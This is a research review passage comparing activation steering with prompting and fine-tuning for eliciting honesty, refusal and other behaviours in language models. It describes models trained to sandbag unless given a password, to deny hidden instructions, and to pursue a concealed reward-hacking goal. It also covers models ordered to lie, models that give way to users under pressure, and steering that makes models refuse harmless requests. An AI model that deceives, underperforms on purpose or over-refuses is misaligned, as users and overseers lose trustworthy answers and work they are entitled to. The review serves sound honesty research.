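Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measure honesty directly. Each of their 1,500 test cases pairs a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, with a pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure, which include continuing a draft that already contains falsehoods, inventing statistics and standing by an earlier lie.

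The test program sends the pressure prompt, then asks the same question neutrally three times. For yes-or-no claims, it adds two indirect questions. A judge model identifies the position each response takes on the claim. The pressured response counts as a lie if the neutral answers agree with one another and it contradicts them. On 150 cases that the researchers labelled by hand, the automatic result matched theirs 86.4% of the time.

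The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so an evasive response counts the same as an honest one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often of the ten models in the paper's main ranking, in 26.6% of cases. But no model gave explicitly honest answers in more than 46% of cases, so Claude must have been evasive or lacked a consistent belief in at least 27%. A higher score may therefore come partly from evasive responses, which are of little use as training examples of honesty.

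Ren and colleagues tried two ways to make Llama 2 Chat more honest. One was a short system prompt that asked for an honest and truthful response. The other, LoRRA, trains a small set of added weights so that the model's later activations move towards those of a model told to be honest. LoRRA uses the same kind of direction as steering but adds no vector during generation. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the prompt raised the honesty score by 12.2 points and LoRRA raised it by 6.6. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the gains were 8.8 points for the prompt and 13.1 for LoRRA. Neither method is clearly better, and the prompt was a first attempt that could be improved.

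*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) later tested three steering methods on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and they raised its MASK honesty score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest for well-known facts and facts stated in the prompt, and smaller for invented statistics. These figures compare a steered model with an unsteered one, so they don't show whether a prompt would have done as well.

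MASK may also be an easier test for newer models. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini score high on MASK's public questions without steering.

### Orders to lie

The most direct comparison of prompts and vectors for honesty comes from Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*. They ordered five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to lie, and counted how often each model still gave the answer it had given when asked plainly. They left out questions the model had first got wrong, so every lie contradicts a correct answer the model had already given.

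To build the vectors, the researchers ran each model on 25 general-knowledge questions, once with an instruction to lie and once with an instruction to tell the truth, and averaged the difference in activations at the last token of the prompt. They tried three layers and five strengths per model. They compared steering with a system prompt that told the model never to state a falsehood, even on request, and tried three wordings of that prompt. They chose the settings on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The table gives the percentage of honest answers on two benchmarks.

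| Model | LIARS' BENCH: neither | Honest prompt | Vector | AI Liar: neither | Honest prompt | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.0 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 27.7 | 26.6 | 88.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 68.4 | 81.7 | 78.1 | 47.8 | 50.9 | 68.5 |
| Falcon3-3B | 80.9 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 73.3 | 75.2 | 72.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 51.1 | 69.1 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 68.8 | 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.7 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 66.5 | 60.7 | 77.5 |

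On LIARS' BENCH, the two methods are level, with an average of about 78% each. On AI Liar, the prompt made almost no difference on average, while the vector raised the average from 56% to 78%. (These averages come from the rows above. The paper prints slightly different ones that don't match its own rows, but they lead to the same conclusion.)

Llama-3.1-8B on AI Liar is the clearest case in which an honesty vector works and an honesty prompt does not. The vector multiplied the odds of an honest answer by about 21. But the starting rate was 27.7%, so honest answers were not rare. If the starting rate were 0.01%, multiplying the odds by the same amount would raise it only to about 0.2%.

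The comparison favours the vector in two ways. The vector could be tuned over fifteen combinations of layer and strength, while the prompt had three wordings. The vector was also derived from orders to lie and tested on orders to lie, so it may mainly make the model disregard such orders.

Researchers who want training examples could get them more easily without a vector. The model already answers every one of these questions truthfully when it isn't told to lie, so they could sample those answers and train the model to give them even when it is told to lie. This is a variant of context distillation. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues prefer to rescale about 4% of the weights in each matrix, which produced more honest answers than either the prompt or the vector in all five models.

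### Models that hide what they know

Removing an order doesn't help if training itself has made the model dishonest. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, studied three models of this kind at Anthropic:

- One solved mathematics problems badly unless the prompt contained a password.
- Another followed encrypted instructions and denied that they existed.
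- The third pursued a hidden goal, exploiting supposed biases in the systems that scored its answers, and concealed this when asked.

Two more settings used the ordinary Claude Sonnet 3.7. In one, it answered MASK questions, and in the other, it gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user's message implied a harmful purpose. The researchers did not let any method use examples of honest answers from the settings themselves, because nobody would have them in a real audit.

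The steering vector came from a single contrast pair. Both texts contained a harmful system prompt and a question about whether the assistant had harmful goals, but one ended in a confession and the other in a denial. Adding the vector at a middle layer, with strengths between 1 and 2, increased honesty, but less than simple prompting and fine-tuning did.

The best fine-tuning method raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. The training data was unrelated to most of the five settings. To create it, the researchers wrote system prompts that encouraged deception, then added an instruction to be honest to get honest responses. They trained the model on those responses with the added instruction removed, which is again a form of context distillation. Prompting was enough to produce the training examples, even though the fine-tuned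 model was more honest than one that was only prompted.

Of these experiments, the multiple-choice setting comes closest to a rare honest behaviour. The researchers kept only questions that Claude answered wrongly under implied harm, so its honesty rate started at 0%. Fine-tuning combined with a prompt raised it to around 80%. The hidden goal was harder to uncover, with honesty rates of 10% for prompting and 36% for fine-tuning. But when the researchers drew four responses from the prompted model and counted a success if any was honest, it did about as well as the best method did with one response. Someone collecting examples could therefore draw several responses and keep the honest ones, if they can identify them.

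Adding random noise to the activations also worked extremely well on the password-locked model, but it did not help elsewhere. As with evaluation awareness, an improvement from steering may therefore come simply from disturbing the activations.

It is also unclear whether models trained to lie believe the opposite of what they write. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may only have learned to produce the sentence. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, shows that many such models fail a test of belief, which makes earlier results hard to interpret. Their post of the same name describes seven families of models trained to lie and finds only limited evidence of the supposed beliefs in most of them. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues raise the same doubt about their password-locked model. When they had it continue the conversation as the user, it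 pointed out an error after 77% of its wrong solutions, but also after 40% of its correct ones.

### Censored facts

Some commercial models provide a more natural test. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used two Qwen3 models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. They sometimes answer correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge. GPT-5.2 generated 960 questions, and the researchers selected 100 that Qwen3-32B answered especially inaccurately. They tested the models on 90 of these and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts drawn from an uncensored model. The scores therefore measure accuracy rather than honesty, although the occasional correct answers suggest that many of the false ones are dishonest.

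Two honesty vectors performed similarly, even though one came from a single pair, like the vector in the Anthropic study, and the other came from 306 pairs. In each of the 306 pairs, the same answer followed an instruction to be accurate and an instruction to be inaccurate. Using so few examples is therefore probably not the main reason steering did poorly in the Anthropic study, although the two studies used different models.

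Steering was not among the most effective methods here either. The most reliable were fine-tuning on general honesty data and two kinds of prompt:

- The first prompt dropped the usual chat format and had the model continue a document that contrasted a censored AI's answer with an unbiased one's.
- The second put 16 of the model's own correct answers to unrelated questions before the real one.

Even examples of ordinary conversation made the answers more honest, which suggests that filling the context weakens the censorship whatever the examples contain. The method became less effective with more than 16 examples, so researchers who test prompts should try several different numbers.

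Fine-tuning worked especially well on the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Ten responses per question from the original model revealed 26% of the facts, compared with 73% from the fine-tuned model. The training data contained nothing about the censored subjects, so these facts must have come from the model's own knowledge. Both kinds of prompt also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. The researchers did not test steering on these larger models because of their size.

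### Giving way to a user who disagrees

A model may also abandon a correct answer simply because the user objects. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) tests this in two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The models answered trivia questions and then received one of four objections, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim to expertise. When its first answer was correct, Qwen2.5-1.5B switched to a wrong one 41.8% of the time, and Llama-3.2-1B did so 43.1% of the time.

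Aamir and Bin Adil then looked for a direction in the residual stream that separates cases where the model is about to switch from cases where it is about to hold firm. They took activations at the last token before the second answer. For each question that produced both outcomes, they calculated the difference between the average activations for the two outcomes, then averaged these differences across questions. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen switch scores higher on this direction than a randomly chosen hold, which is 0.5 for guessing.

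In a pilot with 52 cases, the direction scored 0.81, which looks like a success. But an activation in this model has 1,536 numbers, and with so many dimensions a difference of means can separate almost any two small groups it was computed from. The researchers therefore used four safeguards:

- They scored each question with a direction computed only from other questions. Holding out single cases would not be enough, because different objections to the same answer are almost the same text.
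- They shuffled the labels within each question and repeated the analysis 20 times, to see what scores meaningless labels produce.
- They ran the same procedure on a distinction that certainly exists, between prompts with an objection and prompts without one.
- They decided in advance that a usable direction must score at least 0.70 and clearly beat the shuffled labels.

With the first safeguard, the pilot's score fell to 0.53. On the full data, Qwen scored 0.582, barely above its shuffled-label threshold of 0.574, and Llama scored 0.548, below its threshold of 0.581. The known distinction scored 1.000 in both models, so the procedure can detect a direction when there is one.

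Because neither direction passed, the researchers did no steering. They found that activations just before the answer hardly predict which answers the models will abandon, which makes a vector built from those activations unpromising. This doesn't rule out steering altogether, because a vector could make a model firmer in general even if natural variation along it doesn't predict which questions the model will get wrong. Conversely, Aamir and Bin Adil cite earlier work in which directions from the residual stream detected sycophancy but steered it poorly. The safeguards are easy enough to apply before steering, but the only way to find out whether a vector works is to add it and count the responses. Results may also differ in larger models.

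A program that only searched each response for the correct answer would have understated the rate of giving way by 18 to 24 percentage points. It would have missed cases such as "it's not Mars, it's Venus", where the correct answer, Mars, appears only because the model is retracting it.

### Making a model refuse

Refusal seems better suited to steering with a single vector. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues found that adding one direction to chat models' activations makes them refuse even harmless requests.

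The effect may depend on the size of the model. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, applied CAA to the versions of Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions and found that the effect shrank as the models grew. Their fitted curve is

$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

where $x$ is the number of parameters in billions and $y$ the largest effect at any layer. It gives about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08 for the three models. A curve with three adjustable numbers can pass close to almost any three points, so the formula is no guide to other sizes. Most of the drop also comes between the two smaller models.

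Steering towards refusal had less effect than steering away from it at every model size. Ali and colleagues hypothesise that safety training has already pushed these models close to the maximum rate of refusal. If so, a chat model that already refuses most requests in a test is a poor choice for measuring how much refusal a vector can add.

Steering that works on multiple-choice questions may not work on written responses. In the multiple-choice tests of Panickssery and colleagues, CAA moved refusal in the intended direction in both the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. But when GPT-4 rated the smaller model's free-form responses for refusal, the average scores out of 10 were 4.60, 4.62 and 4.62 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1. The vector had almost no effect, even though the scores had plenty of room to rise.

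A strength of 1 was enough for other behaviours in the same free-form test, such as preferring immediate rewards, where it raised the score from 1.65 to 4.38. A stronger refusal vector might have worked, but these figures don't show that. Fine-tuning on refusing answers raised the refusal score to 5.34, and adding the vector to the fine-tuned model lowered it to 4.42. The vector had pushed the model towards choosing the letter of a refusing answer without making it write more refusals.

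Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) got a better result in a newer test, reported in *AutoLexSteer*. They steered Llama-3.1-8B on 120 harmful requests, using CAA and their own method, which is named after the word game Hangman. Their method builds a vector by taking the average difference in activations between two lists of clues. For refusal, one list suggests the word "refusal" and the other suggests "comply", "explain" or "roleplay". They used the same approach for honesty, which they define as correcting a user's misleading claim instead of agreeing with it.

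A judge model scored each response from 0 to 2 for the target behaviour. The researchers also tried 100 harmless requests and reasonable opinions per behaviour, where a lower score is better.

| Target behaviour | Prompts | Unsteered | CAA | Hangman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Harmful requests | 0.46 | 1.36 | 1.66 |
| Refusal | Harmless requests | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Correcting the user | Misleading claims | 0.39 | 1.24 | 1.54 |
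| Correcting the user | Reasonable opinions | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

CAA clearly increased refusal in free-form text here, unlike in Llama 2 7B. The models, prompts and judges all differ, so the reason for the different results is unknown. Wang, Cowley and colleagues call their behavioural results preliminary, and their paper is mainly about steering word choice.

### Refusing harmless requests

In the table, CAA raised the refusal score by 0.90 on harmful requests and by 0.50 on harmless ones. A model steered this way might refuse to draft a resignation letter. The Hangman vector raised the scores by 1.20 and 0.20 respectively, so a better contrast can reduce the added refusal on harmless requests without eliminating it. The rows for correcting the user show the same pattern, with steered models disputing reasonable opinions.

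Another remedy is to add the vector only when the prompt calls for it. Lee and colleagues proposed this in 2024, in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. In simplified form, the program computes

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } s > \theta \\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $s$ measures how closely the activations on the prompt match a second vector, the condition vector, and $\theta$ is a threshold. The condition vector might come from a comparison of harmful and harmless requests. It decides whether to steer, and the steering vector $v$ decides what the model then does.

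If the condition applied to 90% of harmful requests and wrongly to 5% of harmless ones, and the CAA vector had its usual average effect wherever the program added it, the refusal score would rise by 0.81 on harmful requests, nearly as much as before, but by only 0.025 on harmless ones. With a higher threshold, the program would steer fewer harmless requests but miss more harmful ones. Heyman and Vandeputte's token-specific method can also switch steering off, but it does so separately at each token.

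Researchers who generate training examples do not need a condition for when to add the refusal vector, because they choose the prompts and can add it only to harmful requests.

A condition for honesty would be harder to define. The program would need to detect, often from an ordinary-looking question, that the model is about to write something it believes to be false. Casademunt and colleagues found that simple activation classifiers, trained on the same 306 pairs as their second steering vector, could detect many of the Qwen models' false answers. But Wang, Treutlein and colleagues had poor initial results with simple activation classifiers on MASK and on the model with the hidden goal.

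### Which traits suit steering

Refusal has the best evidence for a single usable direction, but steering is hardly needed to produce it. A system prompt gave the larger Llama 2 model a higher multiple-choice refusal score than the vector did, and most chat models will write a refusal if the prompt tells them to. Refusal is therefore convenient for testing steering methods, but it is a weak example of a behaviour that prompts can't produce.

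How well steering improves honesty depends largely on why the model gives a false answer. Vectors work well when the prompt orders the model to lie, and in Llama-3.1-8B they succeeded where three wordings of an honesty prompt had failed. They have worked less well when training has taught the model to hide something, possibly because vectors built from instructions to lie or tell the truth mainly capture the model's response to those instructions, and the model doesn't rely on them when it repeats a censored answer. Unusual prompt formats and fine-tuning have worked better on such models. In the smallest models, nobody has yet shown a usable direction for giving way under pushback.

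The same method of building a vector can also work for one behaviour but not another. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues instructed five models, four of them the same as before, to give sexist answers. Steering lowered the average rate of sexist answers only from 57.9% to 50.9%, while a system prompt asking for fairness lowered it to 30.2%.

None of these experiments tested whether steering makes a model more willing to admit that it doesn't know something. This differs from avoiding lies, because a model that guesses confidently may not believe anything that contradicts its answer. A test would need questions that the model answers inconsistently when asked several times, and a count of how often it admits to being unsure. It would also need questions the model can answer, since a vector that makes the model say "I don't know" to everything would have the same fault as one that makes it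 refuse harmless requests.

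## When the vector fails on new inputs and new targets

A steering vector can raise the average score on its test questions but be of little use for producing training examples. On some inputs, it may push the model away from the behaviour. It may change which answer letter the model picks but not what the model writes. Or the behaviour may need knowledge or skill that a fixed vector can't supply. These failures need different remedies, so researchers should identify the failure before building another vector.

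### Inputs that the vector pushes the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested CAA on 40 multiple-choice datasets with Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question, they took the score, or logit, that the model gave to the letter matching the behaviour and subtracted the other letter's score, which gives the log-odds of the matching answer over the other one. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line to the results, and called its slope "steerability". A slope of 2 means each unit of strength multiplies the odds of the matching answer by about 7.4. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of the intended effect.

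Every behaviour Tan and colleagues tested had some questions with negative slopes, meaning that steering made the behaviour less likely. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes. The slopes for preferring immediate rewards fell into two separate clusters, and some behaviours hardly responded to steering at all. Tan and colleagues suggest that what people call one behaviour may correspond to several in the model.

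Braun and colleagues found much the same in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets. Adding the vector at a strength of 1 lowered the log-odds of the target answer on about a third of the questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. The problem persisted with all seven types of prompt they used to build vectors, with the log-odds falling on between 29% and 43% of questions.

A vector's average effect can hide the questions on which it makes the behaviour rarer. Suppose a vector raises the log-odds of the behaviour by 3 on two thirds of the questions and lowers them by 1.5 on the rest. The average gain is 1.5, which looks like a moderate success. With a base rate of 0.01%, the behaviour's rate would rise to about 0.2% on the first group and fall to about 0.002% on the second. Researchers could still collect examples, but nearly all would come from the first group.

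Some of the variation comes from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in their contrast pairs, but the corrigibility vector still worked better when the answer that matched the behaviour was B, and a self-awareness vector when it was A. Balancing keeps the letter out of the vector, but it doesn't make the model equally easy to steer towards both letters. The position and wording of the answers explained much of the variation in some datasets, while in others most of it remained unexplained.

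To check for these failures, researchers can measure the vector's effect on each question, swap the answer letters, and report the share of questions where the vector shifts the answer the wrong way. For rare behaviours in written text, counting successes on each question would take far too many samples, so researchers can instead write a target answer for each question and compare its log-probability with and without the vector.

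When one vector pushes the answer to a question the wrong way, another may push it the right way. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared the seven prompt types again in a longer study. Datasets that were easy to steer with one prompt type were usually easy to steer with the others, and many of the correlations were above 0.8. The vectors agreed much less on individual questions, where the effects of the vector built from five worked examples correlated negatively with those of many other vectors. Sampling with several vectors from different sources might therefore work on more questions than raising the strength of one.

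### Two warning signs in the activations

Braun looked for properties of the contrast pairs that predict whether a vector will work. One is whether the activation differences in the pairs agree in direction. In a model whose activations have only two numbers, two behaviours might look like this:

| | Difference in pair 1 | Difference in pair 2 | Steering vector | Cosine similarity of each pair to the vector |
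|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs agree | (4, 1) | (4, −1) | (4, 0) | 0.97 and 0.97 |
| Pairs disagree | (4, 1) | (−2, −1) | (1, 0) | 0.97 and −0.89 |

Adding the vector moves both questions towards the behaviour when the pairs agree. When they disagree, the vector pushes the question in pair 2 to the right, although it should move left. A strength of 4 would move the first question far enough but push the second four times as far in the wrong direction. The two differences have an average length of about 3.2, but they partly cancel, so the vector has a length of 1.

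Both effects appear in Braun's results. Datasets whose differences pointed in similar directions had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. In the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, compared with more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. The share of questions that moved the wrong way was 9.5% to 22.5% on the six most steerable datasets, depending on the prompt type, and about half on the six least steerable.

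The other predictor is how well the two classes of activation separate along the steering vector. Braun measures this with the discriminability index, which divides the distance between the class means by the typical spread within a class:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu^+ - \mu^-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

Here $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the average positions along the vector of activations with and without the behaviour, and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are their variances. With three activations in each class, the positions might be:

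| | Without the behaviour | With the behaviour | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well separated | −1, 0, 1 | 3, 4, 5 | 4.9 |
| Overlapping | −4, 0, 4 | 0, 4, 8 | 1.2 |

In both rows the means are 4 apart, so adding the vector at a strength of 1 moves every activation by 4. In the well-separated case, this moves all three activations without the behaviour into the range of those with it. In the overlapping case, the activation at −4 only reaches 0, the average for activations without the behaviour. A strength large enough to move it to 4 would push the others far past 4. Across the 36 datasets, a higher $d'$ went with larger and more reliable effects.

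Researchers can calculate both numbers before steering, but putting the same instruction in every positive text can inflate the agreement between pairs. Braun's instruction-based vectors were nearly stable after ten pairs, with a cosine similarity to the full-data vector above 0.95 in most datasets. Vectors built from the usual answer-letter pairs needed about 150 pairs. Yet the instruction-based vectors steered no better. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing behaviours within one type of prompt, but not for choosing between types.

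Across 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found almost no correlation (−0.045) between the size of the difference between positive and negative examples and the strength of the trait in steered responses. This doesn't directly contradict Braun, because Bas and Novak did not divide the difference by the spread, and they correlated it with the final level of the trait, not the change that steering caused. But Braun's predictors come from one model answering multiple-choice questions, and they may not hold for written responses.

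Even when the classes overlap along the steering vector, the model may still represent the difference between them. Braun fitted linear classifiers to the same activations and found directions that separated the classes with little or no overlap, even for behaviours that steered poorly. But Braun fitted and tested each classifier on the same 1,000 activations, which can inflate the separation, as it did in Aamir and Bin Adil's pilot. A direction that detects a behaviour may still steer it poorly, as with sycophancy. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a similar result by Frising and Balcells for personality traits.

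### Changed prompts

Researchers often use a vector with a different prompt from the one they built it with, such as their best system prompt. Tan and colleagues built vectors from plain questions and tested them on prompts that also told the model to show or avoid the behaviour. In some tests, the system prompt and the user's message gave opposite instructions. Steering mostly worked well on the same datasets with these prompts as with plain questions, with a rank correlation of 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen. Rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets, and the effects themselves were smaller on average with the changed prompts, particularly in Qwen.

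A vector also tended to transfer less well when the new prompt had a larger effect on the unsteered model. The correlations were weak, at −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. Tan and colleagues point out that the tendency still matters because people want vectors for behaviours that a model doesn't normally show. A researcher might build a vector with a prompt that makes honest answers fairly common, then need it to work on questions where the model almost never gives them.

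Mostly the same datasets were steerable in both models, despite the models' different sizes and training. The rank correlation between the models was 0.769 on plain questions and 0.586 with changed prompts. Poor results are therefore more likely to come from the behaviour or the questions than from quirks of one model. Splitting a broad target such as honesty into narrower ones, each with its own contrast pairs, may help more than tuning the layer and strength further.

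### From answer letters to written answers

CAA takes its vectors from answer letters, but training examples are usually written responses. Panickssery and colleagues tested the same vectors on both formats in Llama 2 7B Chat, adding them at layer 13 with a strength of 1. The multiple-choice scores below are the average probability of the letter matching the behaviour, and the free-form scores are GPT-4's ratings from 0 to 10.

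| Behaviour | Multiple choice, unsteered | Multiple choice, steered | Free-form, unsteered | Free-form, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with other AI systems | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.64 | 0.91 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.81 | 0.90 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 0.34 | 0.62 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
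| Sycophancy | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.74 | 0.89 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

A vector's effect on multiple-choice answers hardly predicts its effect on free-form answers. The vector for immediate rewards produced the largest free-form gain but a slight fall in multiple choice, and refusal showed the reverse. The rank correlation between the two effects across the seven behaviours is about 0.01. Seven behaviours are too few for a precise estimate, but a researcher who had chosen vectors by their multiple-choice results would have rejected the one with the largest free-form gain.

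Most of the free-form questions were a fairly small change from the multiple-choice ones. For six behaviours, the researchers only removed the answer options, so the subject matter stayed the same. They wrote new questions only for sycophancy.

Panickssery and colleagues present sycophancy as a case in which steering carried over to written answers and fine-tuning did not. Fine-tuning lowered the free-form score to 0.00, but it had also failed on multiple-choice questions, the format used for training. The fine-tuned model chose the sycophantic answer to only 44% of new multiple-choice questions, and the average probability of that answer fell from 0.69 to 0.48. The model had not learned sycophancy, so it had no learned behaviour to carry over to written answers. For the other six behaviours, fine-tuning reached at least 84% accuracy on multiple choice and raised every free-form score.

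The steered sycophancy score is also very low, averaging 1.26 over 50 answers. GPT-4 scored answers from 0 (focused entirely on accuracy) to 10 (strongly puts pleasing the user first), so the vector's gain of 0.68 covers about 7% of the range. That average could come from six thoroughly sycophantic answers among 44 almost honest ones, or from a trace of flattery in nearly every answer. Six strong examples would be a good yield for a training set, but 50 faint ones would be useless.

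Researchers can check for this failure by testing the vector in the format they will train on and counting the responses good enough to use as examples. If the vector works only on multiple-choice questions, they can rebuild it from full prompts and written responses before concluding that the behaviour is hard to steer.

### Traits and identities

Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting on free-form responses from Llama 3.1 8B. They built each vector from 200 examples, half produced with prompts for the behaviour and half with prompts for its opposite or for neutral behaviour, and added it at layer 15. For comparison, they prompted the model with a one-line description of who to play. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each response showed the target behaviour, from 0 to 100.

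| Category | Example | Steered | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | Deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types | Pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering had mixed results on rules of style. It produced double spacing well, but often did worse than the baseline at producing capital letters.

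Bas and Novak conclude that steering can adjust a model's dispositions but struggles to inject knowledge or complex identities. But the model already had the knowledge, since it scored 89.1 on public figures when the prompt named them. The experiment therefore shows that a fixed vector is a poor way to call up many different facts, not what happens when a model lacks a fact. When the prompt names Marie Curie, the model can recall her childhood or her work on radium, depending on the question. The steering vector is the same for both questions, and averaging over the examples has removed most of what was specific to either. Response quality for public figures also deteriorated early as steering strength increased, which may account for part of the low score.

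Steering did best on some of the misaligned behaviours. It scored more than 60 points higher than prompting on hallucination, the study's clearest evidence that a vector can produce a behaviour much more strongly than a prompt. But the study tested only one simple prompt template in that comparison, and a better prompt might have closed much of the gap. Damage to the text could also have contributed to the score, because a model that stops responding to the question may invent things for that reason alone.

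### Unused reasoning skills in pretrained models

A model can have skills it seldom uses. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this with pairs of models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and a "thinking" model, made by further training the base model to reason at length. They asked how much of the thinking model's advantage in mathematics they could recover by steering the base model.

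They first sorted sentences from the thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking an intermediate result or setting a subgoal. A small sparse autoencoder found the categories, and a language model named them. They then trained one steering vector per category to make the base model predict what the thinking model had written. To answer a new question, the steered system produces each token as follows:

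1. Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the system writes it.
2. If they disagree, the autoencoder reads the thinking model's activations and selects the most active category.
3. The program adds that category's vector to the base model, at a strength set by a small trained network, and the base model chooses the token.

The system steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, it recovered on average about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base model and its thinking counterpart across three sets of mathematics problems. If the base model solved 40% of the problems and the thinking model 80%, steering would bring the base model to about 70%. For four models trained by distillation (supervised fine-tuning on another model's reasoning), the system recovered only 11% of the gap. It recovered almost nothing for the two smallest distilled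 models and about 15% to 20% for the 14B and 32B models.

Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. The claim about reinforcement learning fits how the method works, since it can only reinforce what the base model sometimes does. The claim about distillation is less certain, because low recovery means only that these vectors could not reproduce what the distilled models had learned. A different intervention might have reproduced more of it.

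The steered model also had a great deal of help from the thinking model, which supplied the text for training the vectors, ran alongside the base model during generation, and determined when to steer and in which direction. The researchers also trained three sets of vectors and kept the one that did best on separate problems. They reasonably argue that so few vectors can't memorise answers, but the choices made during generation carry information too. A choice among 15 categories can carry nearly 4 bits, so an answer of 500 tokens with 25 to 60 steered tokens has room for roughly 100 to 230 bits, while a three-digit number needs only about 10. Nothing suggests that the system passes answers along in this way, but part of the gain could come from guidance on the particular problem rather than from skills the base model already had.

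The result therefore supports the claim that base models have reasoning skills they seldom use, but it gives no practical way to collect examples. Anyone who can run this system already has the thinking model and can sample from it directly. Mack and Turner's search made Qwen-1.8B write out its working without a second model, although the problems were much easier.

### Curved and input-dependent steering

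When contrast pairs disagree, an obvious response is to use different vectors for different inputs. *MetaSteer* (2026) argues that if a concept's representation varies with the input, no single vector can suit every context, and proposes learning an intervention that depends on the context. In the earlier example of disagreeing pairs, such a method could move one question by (4, 1) and the other by (−2, −1). Heyman and Vandeputte's token-specific strength is a more limited version. It could turn the vector off for the second question but couldn't reverse it, because their strengths are never negative.

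Other methods keep one path for all inputs but let it curve. Tan and colleagues explain that this might be necessary because any smooth function looks nearly straight over a short enough distance. A vector's success with small changes on familiar inputs is therefore little evidence that it will work on unfamiliar inputs or for the large changes that rare behaviours usually need.

*Curveball Steering* (2026) uses synthetic data to test how curvature affects steering, with two classes of points on patches of a sphere in 512 dimensions. The advantage of curved steering over straight-line steering grew as the surface became more curved. At any given curvature, stronger steering pushed the points further off the surface. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) studies text-to-image models. Its curved path matched the direction in which prompts moved the activations with an average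 cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.37 for a straight line. The learned paths were still mostly straight. Over the full range of an attribute, curvature accounted for 25% of the variation along the path for hair curliness and 14% for facial expression, and it accounted for less over shorter ranges.

These methods might therefore reduce the number of inputs that steering moves the wrong way, especially at high strengths, but results on synthetic points and images are weak evidence that they would do so for honesty in a language model. More flexible methods also need more data. Braun notes that a family of interventions that is too simple can't fit the behaviour, while one that is too flexible can fit the training examples and fail on other inputs. Positive examples of a rare behaviour are scarce, so overfitting is a serious risk.

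Changing the form of the intervention doesn't supply missing knowledge either. A flexible enough intervention could learn new facts, but only from examples that contain them. Researchers who train it on such examples are back to supervised training, with the new parameters stored outside the model's weights.

### When to stop steering

Researchers can reasonably stop when vectors from at least two different sources, tried at several layers and strengths and combined with the best prompt, still produce no usable examples. To check, they can choose the setting that most raises the probability of written target answers, then sample 3,000 responses to new questions. If the text is readable and none of the responses shows the behaviour, the true rate is probably below 0.1%, so collecting a thousand examples would take more than a million samples.

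Failed responses can help show whether the model lacks a habit or lacks knowledge. If the steered model writes "let me check that" more often but solves no more problems, the vector has produced the wording of the behaviour but not the behaviour itself. Researchers can test this by writing a correct and an incorrect answer in the same style and measuring how much the vector changes the probability of each. If it raises both by the same factor, it has changed only the style.

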